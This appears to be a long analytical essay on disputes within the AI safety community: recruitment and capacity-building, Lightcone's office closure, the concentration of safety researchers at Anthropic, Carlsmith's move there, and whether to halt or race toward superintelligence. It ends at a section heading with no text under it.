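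Bergal gives several reasons for caution about the results. Her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do capacity-building themselves. Respondents knew that a funder was asking, which may have made them think of its grantees. The answers mostly reflect the period from 2020 to 2022, when more people came to AI safety through effective altruism than do now.

Another problem with using the survey to judge growth is that it covers people who entered the field or looked likely to, so it provides little information about students who went to the same university groups and then took jobs in banking. An influence could also be among someone's top four without having been necessary. Carla and Dev's comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be much better evidence.

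Some of the people whose accounts Bergal collected make a stronger claim. Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research definitely wouldn't exist without MATS, where he had time to develop his plans and found his first colleagues. Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood, thinks he probably owes his job to a conversation with Shlegeris at a student retreat. But Bergal says she chose these people because she thinks their work is going well.

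Together, the survey and the accounts are strong evidence that capacity-building affects careers. They don't estimate how many people it adds for a given sum, or show whether those people's work makes a catastrophe less likely. Bergal believes that, on the whole, their work does. Critics of growth mostly dispute this rather than whether recruitment works.

### Why Lightcone closed its offices

Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, opened free offices in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on existential risk and related subjects. Between 500 and 600 people used the offices, which cost about $110,000 a month in rent, food and contractors. Lightcone closed them in March 2023. Oliver Habryka, who led the decision, and his colleague Ben Pace then published their messages to users explaining the closure, under the title *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*.

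Habryka had thought the offices were helping a community that was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. By early 2023 he doubted that it was. The collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried had been a major donor to effective altruist causes, had added to his doubts. He thought building up the community was likely enough to be harmful that he could no longer justify growing it "pretty indiscriminately", though he did not claim to be sure.

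Much of his worry was about capabilities work, which makes AI more powerful. He believed the community's ideas had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He also guessed that safety researchers' work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, had removed an obstacle to selling AI products and so brought in investment. He had hoped that learning about the dangers of AI would make people hesitate, but it seemed to have made them keener to race.

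He also thought the community had become a bad place to think. Researchers told him they had better ideas away from Berkeley, although he didn't know whether this was true of their work. Influential people had asked him to delete or discourage LessWrong posts, including some about OpenAI not taking alignment seriously, without first trying to argue against them. He had given in to pressure to keep interesting but socially awkward people out of the offices, and regretted it. He acknowledged that some of his gloom might be ordinary discomfort at seeing his social circle become more professional.

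Pace complained about the kind of people growth was attracting. He thought many newcomers wanted an interesting, well-paid job among pleasant people. One office user said it was often impossible to tell whether a newcomer was curious about some research or trying to work out how to get rewarded. Pace remembered someone else who was looking for the next Yudkowsky or Christiano but, when asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities mattered, didn't know much about him.

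The people who made the decision may not have shared a crux. One team member wrote in the comments that they had wanted to move on mainly because Lightcone had better uses for its time, whereas Habryka doubted whether the offices were helping at all. Only Habryka's reason would count against someone else opening similar offices.

Several replies accepted the complaints about the community but questioned their connection to the offices. One commenter couldn't see how a shared workplace would cause another FTX or speed up AI, since the people there seemed to disapprove of shortening the time until advanced AI. The commenter added that a list of harms alone was likely to lead to the wrong answer. Another had been at the offices during a MATS summer and reported learning alignment research more than three times as fast as before. One of the post's authors answered that the offices had led people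 to take jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. A member of the team compared Lightcone to the recruitment department of a company that cheats its customers, which may be well run and still contribute to the cheating.

A different reply was that alignment had turned out to be easier than Habryka and Pace assumed. Another commenter argued that if experiments and gradual improvement are enough to make AI safe, training more researchers probably does more good than the accompanying capabilities progress does harm. If alignment is very hard, the extra research achieves little and the harm remains. The difficulty of alignment could therefore be a crux in the growth dispute even for people who agree on how much safety researchers speed up AI, though it wasn't one for Farah.

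Lightcone soon went back to providing space and now runs Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley. In early 2025, a reader asked in the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* what had changed. The team replied that Lighthaven mostly charges for what it provides and mainly hosts events. It has 10 to 20 permanent residents, while about 100 people had more or less permanent access to the old offices, and the team felt good about supporting everyone in the smaller group. The team had objected to growing a community without choosing whom to support, so the closure is not evidence against every kind of capacity-building.

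### Who counts in the denominator

Habryka also suspected in the thread that a large share of people in the field mainly wanted to "make AI Alignment seem legit" rather than solve alignment, for instance by getting established professors to take it up or by choosing research that would persuade other AI researchers to take it seriously. This isn't necessarily harmful, and Habryka liked some of the results, but he worried about what happens to a field when most people in it are doing this.

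A commenter called Thomas guessed that 10–20% of the field fell into this group. Habryka thought it was about 70%, going by funding and full-time staff. Another commenter suggested that they were using different totals for the size of the field. Habryka might be counting people who had received a grant, started a PhD and produced no alignment research, along with most of the Anthropic staff who work on capabilities, while Thomas might be leaving them out.

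Suppose, using invented numbers, that Thomas has 100 people in mind, 15 of whom mainly seek legitimacy. If Habryka counts another 200 people, 195 of them would have to mainly seek legitimacy to bring the share to 70%. If he counts another 400, 335 would have to. The difference in denominators could explain the whole gap only if the great majority of the people Thomas leaves out mainly seek legitimacy. The commenter who raised the point guessed that it explained 10–30% of the difference, which seems reasonable.

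They were also measuring different things. Rohin Shah, who works on alignment at DeepMind, estimated that about 10% of his teams' effort went into legitimacy, and said it had been nearer 20% during one project. Habryka had been asking about motives. Shah doubted that anyone could measure motives, but guessed that legitimacy accounted for between 10% and 50% of them. Habryka had also probably thought a remark Shah made about his immediate collaborators referred to the whole DeepMind team.

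Shah thought the crux was whether the experimental projects were useful. He expected Habryka to consider them "basically useless", and he disagreed. They would learn more about growth by settling that question than by agreeing on a percentage. Even a correct percentage describes only the people already in the field, and a funder needs to know what the next fifty people to join would do.

### A crux test in the comments

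Three years later, some of the same questions came up in the comments on Bergal's post. One commenter estimated that half of the people who take up AI safety in the coming year may never catch up with the best AI systems at research. The commenter expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028 and would already put less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment.

A second commenter replied that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes through their research. Someone then asked whether they thought this because they believed most current alignment research is useless. The second commenter said they did believe that, because most work in any field is useless, but that it was not really why they held their view. They think people do the most good by helping others understand AI and what is at stake, or by building tools that could help countries, companies and politicians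 coordinate.

This answer could spare an opponent a long defense of alignment research, but it is only part of a crux test. The second commenter didn't say what they would conclude if an extra alignment researcher turned out to do a lot of good. In that case, much of a newcomer's impact might come through research, and it would matter whether AI overtook them.

But the second commenter also rejected the argument on the grounds that capable newcomers already use AI models to improve their work and can contribute without five years of research experience. As with Ben's crocodiles and poisoned water, anyone trying to change the commenter's mind would have to show both that research matters and that newcomers will soon be unable to do it.

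The discussion narrowed the disagreement. One participant objected that people who can't help with research will struggle to find mentors and collaborators, even if their impact would come from other work. Another conceded that the argument about being overtaken applies much less to policy and communications. The two sides could therefore agree on recruiting future policy advisers while still disagreeing about recruiting future researchers.

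Another commenter argued that growing the community is urgent because more funding is coming. Anthropic's staff are likely to give a lot to AI safety, and wider alarm about AI may bring in more. Once money is plentiful, the field will lack good people and projects to fund. Capacity-building produces both but takes time to show results, so the commenter thought people should start now.

Habryka and Pace had watched the community grow when money was plentiful, and Habryka thought the extra money and status had made its social life worse. A Lightcone team member warned in 2023 that a funder who simply hands out money will likely get nothing, noise, or people using the money to pursue whatever already gets rewarded. More money makes good people more valuable but also harder to tell apart from people who have come for the money.

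### Four candidate cruxes

Whether past growth had done more good than harm was a crux for Habryka in 2023, and he acted on it. Bergal's best guess is that work on catastrophic risks has been very positive overall, even counting Bankman-Fried's actions. She recognises that this may be a major crux for other people, but she mostly leaves the opposing arguments aside and invites those people to talk to her in person.

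The commenter on her post who suggested that capacity-building has so far done more harm than good counted the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among its results. Habryka replied that this was plausible but not obvious. Anyone who counts the harms that broadly should count the benefits just as broadly, including a long public record of taking the problem seriously that people now draw on when trying to work out what to do about AI.

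The dispute depends heavily on how much the community sped up AI. In the thread on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, one person estimated about five years. Another had thought people were claiming 10 to 40 years, and would not give up the whole history of LessWrong to delay AI by five. A third argued that even if the community had given the field a ten-year head start, a world without the community would reach artificial general intelligence less than four years after ours, because cheaper chips would let somebody else try the same ideas.

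Historians could estimate how much the community has sped up AI by checking, for each major advance, how far behind the nearest team without ties to the community was. If rivals were usually a few months behind, the speed-up was probably small. People would still have to decide how much a year's delay is worth. The estimate would also be less useful for judging future growth than past growth, because so many people outside the community now work on AI that another training programme can hardly speed it up as much as founding a company did.

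Habryka now seems to care more about where newcomers end up. In 2026 he wrote that he could predict fairly well which kinds of capacity-building would be good and which bad. Roughly, he considered it bad to send people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or becoming powerful themselves, and good to put them where their main incentive is to help others accurately understand what is going on. Another commenter worried mainly that safety programmes might supply capabilities researchers.

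The usual reply is that a programme can raise the proportion of safety researchers even if many of its graduates go into capabilities. One commenter illustrated this with made-up numbers: if a programme added 500 people each to groups of 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, the ratio would fall from 10:1 to 7:1. The same commenter cited a survey of MATS alumni in which 49% were working on alignment or control at an organisation, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on capabilities. A commenter from MATS gave a less favourable figure of eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities.

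Both figures depend on what counts as a safety job. One person replied with a warning that some alignment work makes today's systems reliable enough to sell without helping to control much more capable ones. Someone who believes this would move part of the 49% to the other figure. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the researcher David Krueger told Transformer that many people feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced models, which is a reason to expect many newcomers to work at companies. Job advice may also steer newcomers toward companies. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* criticises 80,000 Hours for listing jobs that help AI companies grow commercially, such as prompt engineering and IT support.

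Career records could settle much of this dispute if they covered several years and included applicants the programmes rejected. Whoever classifies the jobs should see a description of each person's work but not the job title or employer. If each side classified the same sample separately, the results would show how much of their disagreement is about the facts and how much is about what counts as safety work.

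Whether impact comes through research or through informing people is close to a crux for the second commenter under Bergal's post, at least when combined with their view of how fast newcomers can learn. The answer affects which programmes to grow more than it affects whether to grow. Bergal's list of promising projects includes videos for new audiences, introductory workshops for policymakers and journalists, and events that bring together people from different camps, none of which needs to produce researchers. Informing people can also backfire. Bergal lists misrepresenting important ideas to a broad audience among the possible harms, and Habryka had feared in 2022 that talk of alignment mostly made people excited about building AI.

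Someone could compare the two routes by asking officials and company leaders who made important safety decisions what changed their minds, and by tracing who invented the safety methods that companies use. The interviews would share a weakness with Coefficient's survey, since people don't always know what influenced them. Their answers would be more convincing if documents from the time supported them.

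Training time is a crux for the commenter who expects AI to overtake newcomers, but only for research. With a 2028 deadline, someone who started in March 2026 and needed a year to become useful would have about nine to 21 months of useful research left, while someone who needed three years would have none. In the multiplier argument, recruiting has to succeed more often to be worthwhile when careers are shorter. If only one useful year remains, spending a year to recruit one equally able person is never worth it.

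A defender of capacity-building replied that many people, including some university students, start doing useful work within a year of getting involved, and another commenter had seen the same with high-school students. These may be the most memorable cases, so programmes could record how long every participant takes to produce something that an outside researcher, who doesn't know the author, considers useful. The same researcher could also judge work that an AI system produced without the newcomer's help. If the newcomers' work were no better than the AI system's, the first commenter would be right to stop recruiting researchers, even if the newcomers had learned quickly.

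## The dispute over concentrating safety talent in one company

In 2026 a LessWrong commenter claimed that more than half of the "talent-weighted" safety people in effective altruism work at Anthropic. When asked why, the commenter said they had counted people in spreadsheets over the years, checked the number with others, and now guessed about 55%. Listing organisations with full-time safety staff had put the share well above half, but they thought that was an overcount.

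The two commenters disagreed about whether to treat effective altruists and Anthropic's leadership as one group. The first thought the overlap in staff justified this, because people tend to defer to their employer. The second replied that people can have close social ties and still hold very different views. The second was also skeptical of the 55% figure, especially if it covered non-technical people. The first gave no names or weights, so nobody else can check it.

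### Counting safety staff

A public count from the year before produced a very different result. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety, of whom only 40 (7%) are at Anthropic, compared with 50 at UK AISI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. A separate list of about 500 people in policy and other non-technical work has no entry for Anthropic.

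*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* bases its headcounts on an intuitive guess for each organisation, which its author made after looking at staff pages, LinkedIn and published research. It counts company staff only if their team worked full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. One reader was surprised that the company figures were so low, and the author agreed that they might be underestimates. Someone from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence commented that the centre's figure of 25 people was too high, because perhaps only a quarter of its work is relevant.

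For 40 people to make up 55% of a field of about 600, each would have to count as much as 17 people elsewhere. Hardly anyone would accept that, so the two counts must include different people. If, to use invented numbers, Anthropic had 200 safety people and half of the people elsewhere had nothing to do with effective altruism, each person at Anthropic would only have to count as much as 1.7 others.

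OpenAI's safety headcount depends heavily on the definition used. In March 2026, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated safety staffing at the AI companies and concluded that everyone might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to a summary on the website Mentat, she counted about 373 people at four companies, including two or three at xAI and about 200 at OpenAI, 13 times the earlier figure for OpenAI. If the other two companies are Anthropic and Google DeepMind, they have about 170 safety staff between them, and Anthropic has fewer than OpenAI.

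The best evidence that Anthropic employs a large share of safety talent is a list that Beth Barnes, who founded METR, gave in response to a complaint that METR had absorbed too much of the community's talent. She said that only two or three METR employees had worked full-time on technical safety before they joined. She then named, from memory, 30 people at Anthropic with several years' experience of such work, and guessed that about 30 more were less clear cases.

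One participant in that discussion thought technical work was among the less valuable kinds of safety work, and would give more weight to generalists, founders and good communicators. Anthropic's share of the talent would probably be smaller on that weighting. Anthropic plausibly employs more experienced technical safety researchers than any other organisation, but there is no good public evidence that it employs most of the field's talent.

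Someone could make a better estimate by publishing a list of people and calculating Anthropic's share under several definitions of safety talent. Raters who saw each person's record but not their employer could decide how much weight to give each person. The list would also need updating as people change jobs. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) described a "one-sided talent war", though it was about engineers in general.

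### Carlsmith's decision to join

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, where he led a team that examined the beliefs behind its work on AI. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he goes through the objections to taking such a job and says how much each matters to him.

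Some people think Anthropic does more harm than good, because it intensifies the race between companies and might itself build something catastrophic. Carlsmith tentatively thinks it does more good than harm. He thinks frontier companies are unusually well placed to study alarming behaviour in the newest models, set an example of good practice and support the right regulation, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He warns that this thought experiment can mislead, because if Anthropic didn't exist, its staff would be doing something else, perhaps something better.

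He also says Anthropic's overall effect is "not a decisive crux" for him. If he came to believe the company was harmful, he could still work there as long as his own work did good. He admits a new employee should normally expect to strengthen whatever the institution is already doing, so anyone joining a harmful one needs a specific reason to think they will be an exception. But he knows people who do valuable safety work at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful than Anthropic.

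Another objection is that AI companies have strong incentives to resist capability restraint (Carlsmith's term for slowing or halting frontier AI development), so people who want restraint should perhaps work elsewhere. Carlsmith thinks restraint is extremely important, but he also wants people to work on making AI systems safe. Even if he thought restraint should be the main focus, he wouldn't conclude that outsiders are generally better placed to promote it, since companies can share credible evidence of danger and support regulation. Whether restraint should take priority is therefore not a crux for him either.

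He accepts that Anthropic's large share of the community's talent is a real problem. It could lead to groupthink, make people reluctant to criticise the company, and leave the community too exposed if Anthropic fails. He replies that his particular work is best done at Anthropic and that having many colleagues with similar concerns has benefits. Beyond that, he is "mostly just biting the bullet" on adding to the concentration. But he thinks others should consider carefully whether they would be more useful at a nonprofit, a government body or another company.

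Freedom of speech, by contrast, is close to a crux for whether Carlsmith stays at Anthropic. He writes a lot in public, and if he finds that he can't do roughly the amount and type of public writing he wants to, he will view that as a strong reason to leave. He agreed terms with the company before joining. He needs approval to write about his work there, but can write freely about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He will also keep the communications staff informally updated about what he plans to write on AI. He expects some friction and social pressure.

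Carlsmith is less sure how to protect his judgement. He published many of his views before joining and plans to keep talking to people who disagree, but he doesn't want to commit to learning nothing from his colleagues. In the comments, a reader asked why he would accept equity, which could lose a lot of value if he concluded that a model was too dangerous to release. He agreed that there was a conflict of interest. He decided to accept the equity for now, partly to donate money and partly for his own security and for his family, and to keep reconsidering.

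An Anthropic employee replied that a person's social and professional surroundings distort their judgement far more than equity does, and that even living in Berkeley or San Francisco has perhaps ten times the effect of equity. If so, giving up equity would help only a little, and moving to a nonprofit in the same city wouldn't help much either, because the researcher would keep most of the same friends.

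The remaining objection is that joining Anthropic signals to the public that its conduct is acceptable. Carlsmith tries to limit this by saying exactly what he does and doesn't endorse. He thinks there is a double-digit percent chance that technology of this kind destroys humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He says that in a wiser world, nobody would allow Anthropic or its competitors to build superintelligence with current knowledge. He doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own today, though he thinks a time may come when it should drop out of the race.

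Carlsmith's most likely reason for leaving Anthropic would be that he could do better work elsewhere. He says much of his uncertainty is about this comparison, but he chooses not to explain it publicly. A critic could therefore prove that Anthropic does more harm than good without changing his decision, and would have little information to use in arguing about the comparison that matters most to him.

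### One company and one more employee

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company raises the risk of a catastrophe by one percentage point, and that one more safety researcher there would lower it by a thousandth of a point. The company is harmful, but hiring the researcher is good. If the researcher could lower the risk by two thousandths of a point at a government institute, they should go there instead. So whether a company is good or harmful overall doesn't determine whether one more person should work there.

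These questions are easier to separate if the researcher's work has no effect on the rest of the company. Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that it does have an effect at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In Ellen's view, good safety work there may do harm because safety techniques help companies turn models into products, and research on dangerous capabilities can give other people ideas for building them. Ellen also argues that visible safety teams help a company recruit idealistic engineers, reassure politicians and sell to consumers.

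80,000 Hours replied that working at a company could be the best step for some of its readers, even in roles outside safety. One commenter argued that if you turn down the job, the company will hire someone less skilled and less concerned about safety, so the harm will happen anyway. But if the replacement would be nearly as good, you add little by taking the job. The argument works best for someone who would raise concerns that a replacement wouldn't.

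Ellen answered that looking at one person's decision is too limited. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending these jobs and explained why, a whole community might notice that the companies had not kept their side of the bargain. Carlsmith was deciding about one job, but an adviser may influence hundreds of people. A hundred researchers could each be right that one more person at Anthropic makes almost no difference to the concentration of talent, and still together create the problem they all acknowledge.

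The 2025 post *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic* is an April Fools' joke with a serious point, which is that the value of leaving depends on where people go next. It urges researchers to quit and start a safer company under a nonprofit board that can fire the chief executive, and it presents both ideas as new. But Anthropic's founders had themselves left OpenAI, saying they wanted to put safety first, and OpenAI already had such a board.

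A serious critique of Anthropic on the Effective Altruism Forum asks employees to write down in advance what evidence would cause them to leave. This is the crux test from earlier, and having a written answer makes it harder to move the threshold once the evidence arrives. An employee who can't think of any such evidence may be staying for reasons that don't depend on evidence.

### Anthropic or Google DeepMind

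Mark Xu, an alignment researcher, accepts that some safety people will work at frontier companies. In *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, he argues that more of them should consider Google DeepMind because it has plenty of talent and owns its computers, so it may build the most capable models. Anthropic rents computing power from companies such as Amazon, which could one day decide to compete with it instead of supplying it.

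Xu also suspected that Anthropic would attract more safety researchers than was best for the world, because its stronger safety culture made it a more pleasant place for them to work. He had heard that many people join Anthropic without considering DeepMind, though he had no first-hand evidence. DeepMind had also recently opened a safety team in the Bay Area, which removed one practical reason for choosing Anthropic.

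Xu thinks the choice between these two companies probably matters less than whether to work at a frontier company at all. He warns that if an AI disaster happens, the public may regard everyone who worked at such companies as corrupted, even those who tried to prevent it. A commenter pointed out that Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Barnes had all moved successfully from companies to governments or nonprofits. Xu answered that he was worried about how people would see former employees after a disaster, which these careers can't show.

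One reply was that the best allocation of safety talent depends on whether safety at a company is more like an O-ring or Swiss cheese. In an O-ring process, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, every part has to work. In the Swiss cheese model, a company has several layers of protection, each with holes, and a disaster happens only if a problem gets through every layer.

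As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose safety at each company depends on five independent teams. At Anthropic, four teams succeed 90% of the time and one succeeds 50% of the time, while all five teams at DeepMind succeed 50% of the time. You can raise one of the weak teams, at either company, to 90%.

| | Chance of avoiding disaster at Anthropic | Chance of avoiding disaster at DeepMind |
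|---|---|---|
| Every team must succeed | rises from 33% to 59% | rises from 3% to 6% |
| One success is enough | rises from 99.995% to 99.999% | rises from 96.9% to 99.4% |

A safety researcher helps more at the weaker company if every company's safety team must succeed, and at the stronger one if a single success is enough. The real situation is somewhere in between. People who agree about which company is safer may therefore disagree about where to work because they have different ideas of how safety fails.

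Another commenter named two cruxes: whether outsiders or new staff could change DeepMind's culture and decisions, and how close Anthropic was to having a good enough safety culture. The commenter thought Anthropic fell short but might get there, and that DeepMind was too far off to do so. They would consider Anthropic's culture good enough if the company used some of its social capital to explain why the problem is hard, and planned to call for a global shutdown of 20 years or more in at least some circumstances.

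Others objected that published research is useful regardless of where the researchers work, and that people in AI safety overlook DeepMind's strengths. For instance, its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has supported an international project modelled on CERN, and its governance team has written about international coordination.

The argument for spreading safety talent out can extend beyond AI companies. *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed* (2026) recommends putting safety specialists in banks, hospitals and software companies, much as airlines employ their own safety staff rather than relying on Boeing's. Since 2011, American banking regulators have expected banks' financial models to be challenged by informed people who are independent of the models' builders. But the post is mainly about harms that arise when people use AI systems, and it accepts that some interpretability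 research needs access to models and computing power that few places outside the frontier companies have. It makes a good case for hiring more safety specialists outside those companies, but a weaker one for moving researchers who study the internals of the newest models.

### What insiders can change

Both sides make claims about what safety-minded employees can do inside the company. Carlsmith hopes to influence Claude and perhaps the company, while critics expect the company to influence him. Events in 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence, but much of it fits either view.

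A commenter asked Carlsmith why he had not signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence, and pointed out that several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had. So at least some employees can publicly support a policy that their leaders have not endorsed. The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" (2026) is further evidence that staff will take a public position together. Showing that a letter influenced a company requires knowing what the company had planned and whether it changed those plans in response. A list of signatures also can't show how many other employees agreed but kept quiet.

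Resignations are even harder to interpret. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) quotes the letter Mrinank Sharma wrote when he resigned from Anthropic in February 2026. His departure shows that someone can leave and explain why publicly, but not how much influence he had at the company or whether those who stayed had more. The silence of people who left earlier is weak evidence that they were satisfied, because Anthropic used to have secret non-disparagement agreements. Carlsmith says the company has discontinued these and no longer enforces the old ones.

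Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it intends to have as its models become more capable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Having many safety-minded employees was not enough to keep the pledge in place.

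This doesn't show that those employees lacked influence, because many of them may have wanted the change. A participant in a discussion on Mahajan's LessWrong page said that a report on protecting models from theft had shown how hard it would be to reach the required level of security, and that they should have stopped trusting the old policy then. Someone in the discussion also observed that Anthropic employees were talking about the new policy but were more preoccupied with a story about the US Department of War. That is one person's impression, but it doesn't suggest that employees revolted.

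The change is better evidence about the company's promises. Carlsmith had already written that earlier revisions to the policy showed the limits of voluntary commitments, especially as competition increases. He was also wary of any plan that depended on Anthropic doing the right thing at great cost to its business. The change weakens the case for staying at Anthropic much more for someone who joined because they expected it to keep the pledge than for someone who joined to work on Claude's character.

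Anthropic could provide better evidence of insiders' influence by publishing early drafts of a policy change alongside employees' objections, so that readers could see which objections led to revisions. An anonymous survey, proposed on LessWrong, could also ask staff how likely they would be to stop work for two years on full pay if the chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked them to. It would then ask whether their answer would change if Anthropic and OpenAI were one to three years from AGI. The results would help show whether staff would support a decision to stop, but not whether Amodei would make one.

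### Evidence that could change people's minds

The most useful crux to investigate first is whether adding safety researchers at Anthropic has diminishing returns, because the answer bears on individual job decisions even if people still disagree about the company as a whole. Xu's argument relies on the next safety researcher usually adding less at Anthropic than at DeepMind. Carlsmith seems likely to leave if he concludes he could do more elsewhere, but his work is specialised, so a finding about the average researcher might not change his mind. A funder could ask safety teams at several organisations what they would do with one more researcher and what they would drop if they lost one. Outside researchers could then compare the answers without knowing which team gave them.

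Being free to speak independently is close to a crux for Carlsmith, though he thinks he is more likely to leave Anthropic for better work elsewhere. His case is easier to track than most because he published so much before joining. In a year or two, readers can check whether he still writes about the risks from AI as often and as bluntly, and whether he criticises Anthropic when he criticises its competitors. A larger study could compare researchers who joined frontier companies with others who turned down offers. It should also survey those who joined about whether their company blocked anything they wanted to publish and what they decided not to write, because self-censorship leaves no record.

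Spreading safety researchers across organisations might not make them as independent as it seems. Anthropic employees can have the company match equity they pledge to charity, at up to three to one for early staff, so nonprofits that work on AI safety may come to depend on money from Anthropic. Researchers at those nonprofits might then hesitate to criticise the company, for much the same reason an employee would. Nonprofits could publish the share of their income that comes from the company and its staff.

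People who worry about a single point of failure want the community to survive if Anthropic collapses, loses access to computing power or stops caring about safety. Carlsmith lists this among the costs of concentration, but it isn't a crux for him. Barnes's list suggests that part of the danger may be smaller than it looks. Of the 30 people she named, 21 had spent several years on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so experienced researchers do change employers. OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, which Intelligibberish says the company disbanded in February 2026, could be a useful test. If its members were soon doing similar work elsewhere, the loss of an employer would be less serious. But if Anthropic's researchers all came to share a mistaken belief about safety, they would take it to their new jobs.

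The main argument for concentration, suggested by one of Xu's commenters, is that strong researchers become more productive when many work in one place, because they learn from each other and get better feedback. One test would be to compare researchers' work before and after they joined a large team with the work of similar people who stayed in small ones. The same commenter guessed that Anthropic gives its safety researchers more computing power than DeepMind does, which could also make them more productive, so the test would have to separate the two effects. A funder can buy a small nonprofit more computing power much more easily than it can supply dozens of experienced colleagues.

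## The dispute over building superintelligence safely or halting it

Tegmark used the 2025 statement to distinguish Camp A, which would race to build superintelligence safely, from Camp B, which opposes racing. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the 2023 warning about extinction, which didn't call for a halt. No head of an American frontier company signed the 2025 statement.

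Signatures are a rough guide to what people believe, since someone who doesn't sign may want to race, dislike the wording, distrust public opinion or worry about their job. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark mentions someone at a leading company who would have signed but feared for their career, and he asks such people how many colleagues would have to sign first. An OpenAI employee replied in the comments that nobody there should feel intimidated, but wouldn't sign because a prohibition might push companies and countries into developing AI in secret. Another commenter would happily have signed if the statement had included only the condition about safety and not the one about public support.

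### Redrawing the line

Some commenters wanted to divide Camp B into people who say "never" and people who say "not until it is safe". Both want a moratorium now, but one commenter thought that people who hope for superintelligence eventually might reject measures that would rule out ever building it. A moratorium reviewed every five years might suit them but disappoint the "never" group. The crux between the two groups is whether a safe superintelligence would be a good thing, which is partly a question of values. The difficulty of alignment doesn't divide them, at least until somebody claims to have solved it.

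The commenter who redrew the camps around two forecasts, whether the race can be stopped and whether superintelligence can be built safely during it, also described a third group. Its members are unsure about both forecasts and want both efforts to have enough resources. Another participant thinks we can neither stop nor control superintelligence, but supports work on both because either might succeed. If the camps are divided by forecast, the cruxes are factual, but a person's forecasts don't always predict what they will do.

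One critic called the third group "fake" because, in the critic's view, nearly everyone who claims to support both strategies ends up helping the race. Others answered that a position can be genuine even if some people profess it dishonestly. The critic was describing people, whereas the three groups were proposed as a way to classify views. The crux test can show what would follow if someone held a view, but finding out whether they act on it requires looking at what they fund and where they work.

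Several people objected to naming camps because they feared that asking which side people are on would harden the sides and make it harder for people to change their minds. A supporter of the 2025 statement replied that the community had been a "conflationary alliance", in which a vague shared label hides incompatible aims. The supporter argued that if one group's plan would kill everyone, saying so is more important than keeping the conversation comfortable. The objectors and the supporter could agree completely about AI and still disagree about whether the sharper language would gain more support than it lost.

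### Plan 1 and Plan 2

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark on LessWrong, sorts strategies instead of people. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build aligned superintelligence later, from a better position. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go well even if the race continues. Its author works on Plan 1 but says the two plans aren't opposed. People who think Plan 1 will probably fail can still say publicly that it would be good if it worked.

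The post also claims that Plan 2 gets far more money, so an extra dollar may do more for Plan 1 even to someone who has more hope for Plan 2. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a halt is 5%, and that humanity's chance of surviving is 90% with a halt and 50% in a race. The total chance of survival is then 52% (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.5). Raising the chance of a halt by one percentage point adds 0.4 points to this total, while raising the chance of surviving a race by one point adds 0.95. If both cost the same, a funder should pay for safety research. But if so few people work on a halt that the same money would raise its chance by three points, the total would rise by 1.2 points, and the funder should pay for that work instead, even though the chance of a halt would still be only 8%.

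A pessimist who gives humanity only a 10% chance of surviving a race would gain 0.8 points for each point added to the chance of a halt, which is double the optimist's gain but still less than 0.95. Pessimists usually also think that safety research achieves less per dollar, and this may separate them from optimists more than their overall forecast does. Two people could therefore agree about how dangerous a race is but disagree about strategy because they differ on where money would achieve more.

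The plans conflict in some ways. One commenter pointed out that someone who is confident about alignment and isn't trying to stop the race has a reason to go faster. The post invites anyone who thinks Plan 1 would be harmful even if it succeeded to explain why, comparing it with what will happen by default. Comparing a halt with a race in which the leader spends its whole advantage on safety would make the halt too easy to reject.

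*Plan 1 and Plan 2* also proposed "model syncing", in which two people try to understand each other's picture of the world and find their cruxes, without trying to persuade each other. Its author had studied Paul Christiano's arguments closely three years before, but still couldn't see how they led to such a low chance of disaster in a race with little time to spare, and offered to spend several hours model syncing with an established researcher. Like double crux, model syncing tries to find out what someone's view depends on, but it can succeed even if the two people share no crux. It is better suited to people with a whole picture of the future to explain than to people choosing between two grants.

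### Who would hold the power

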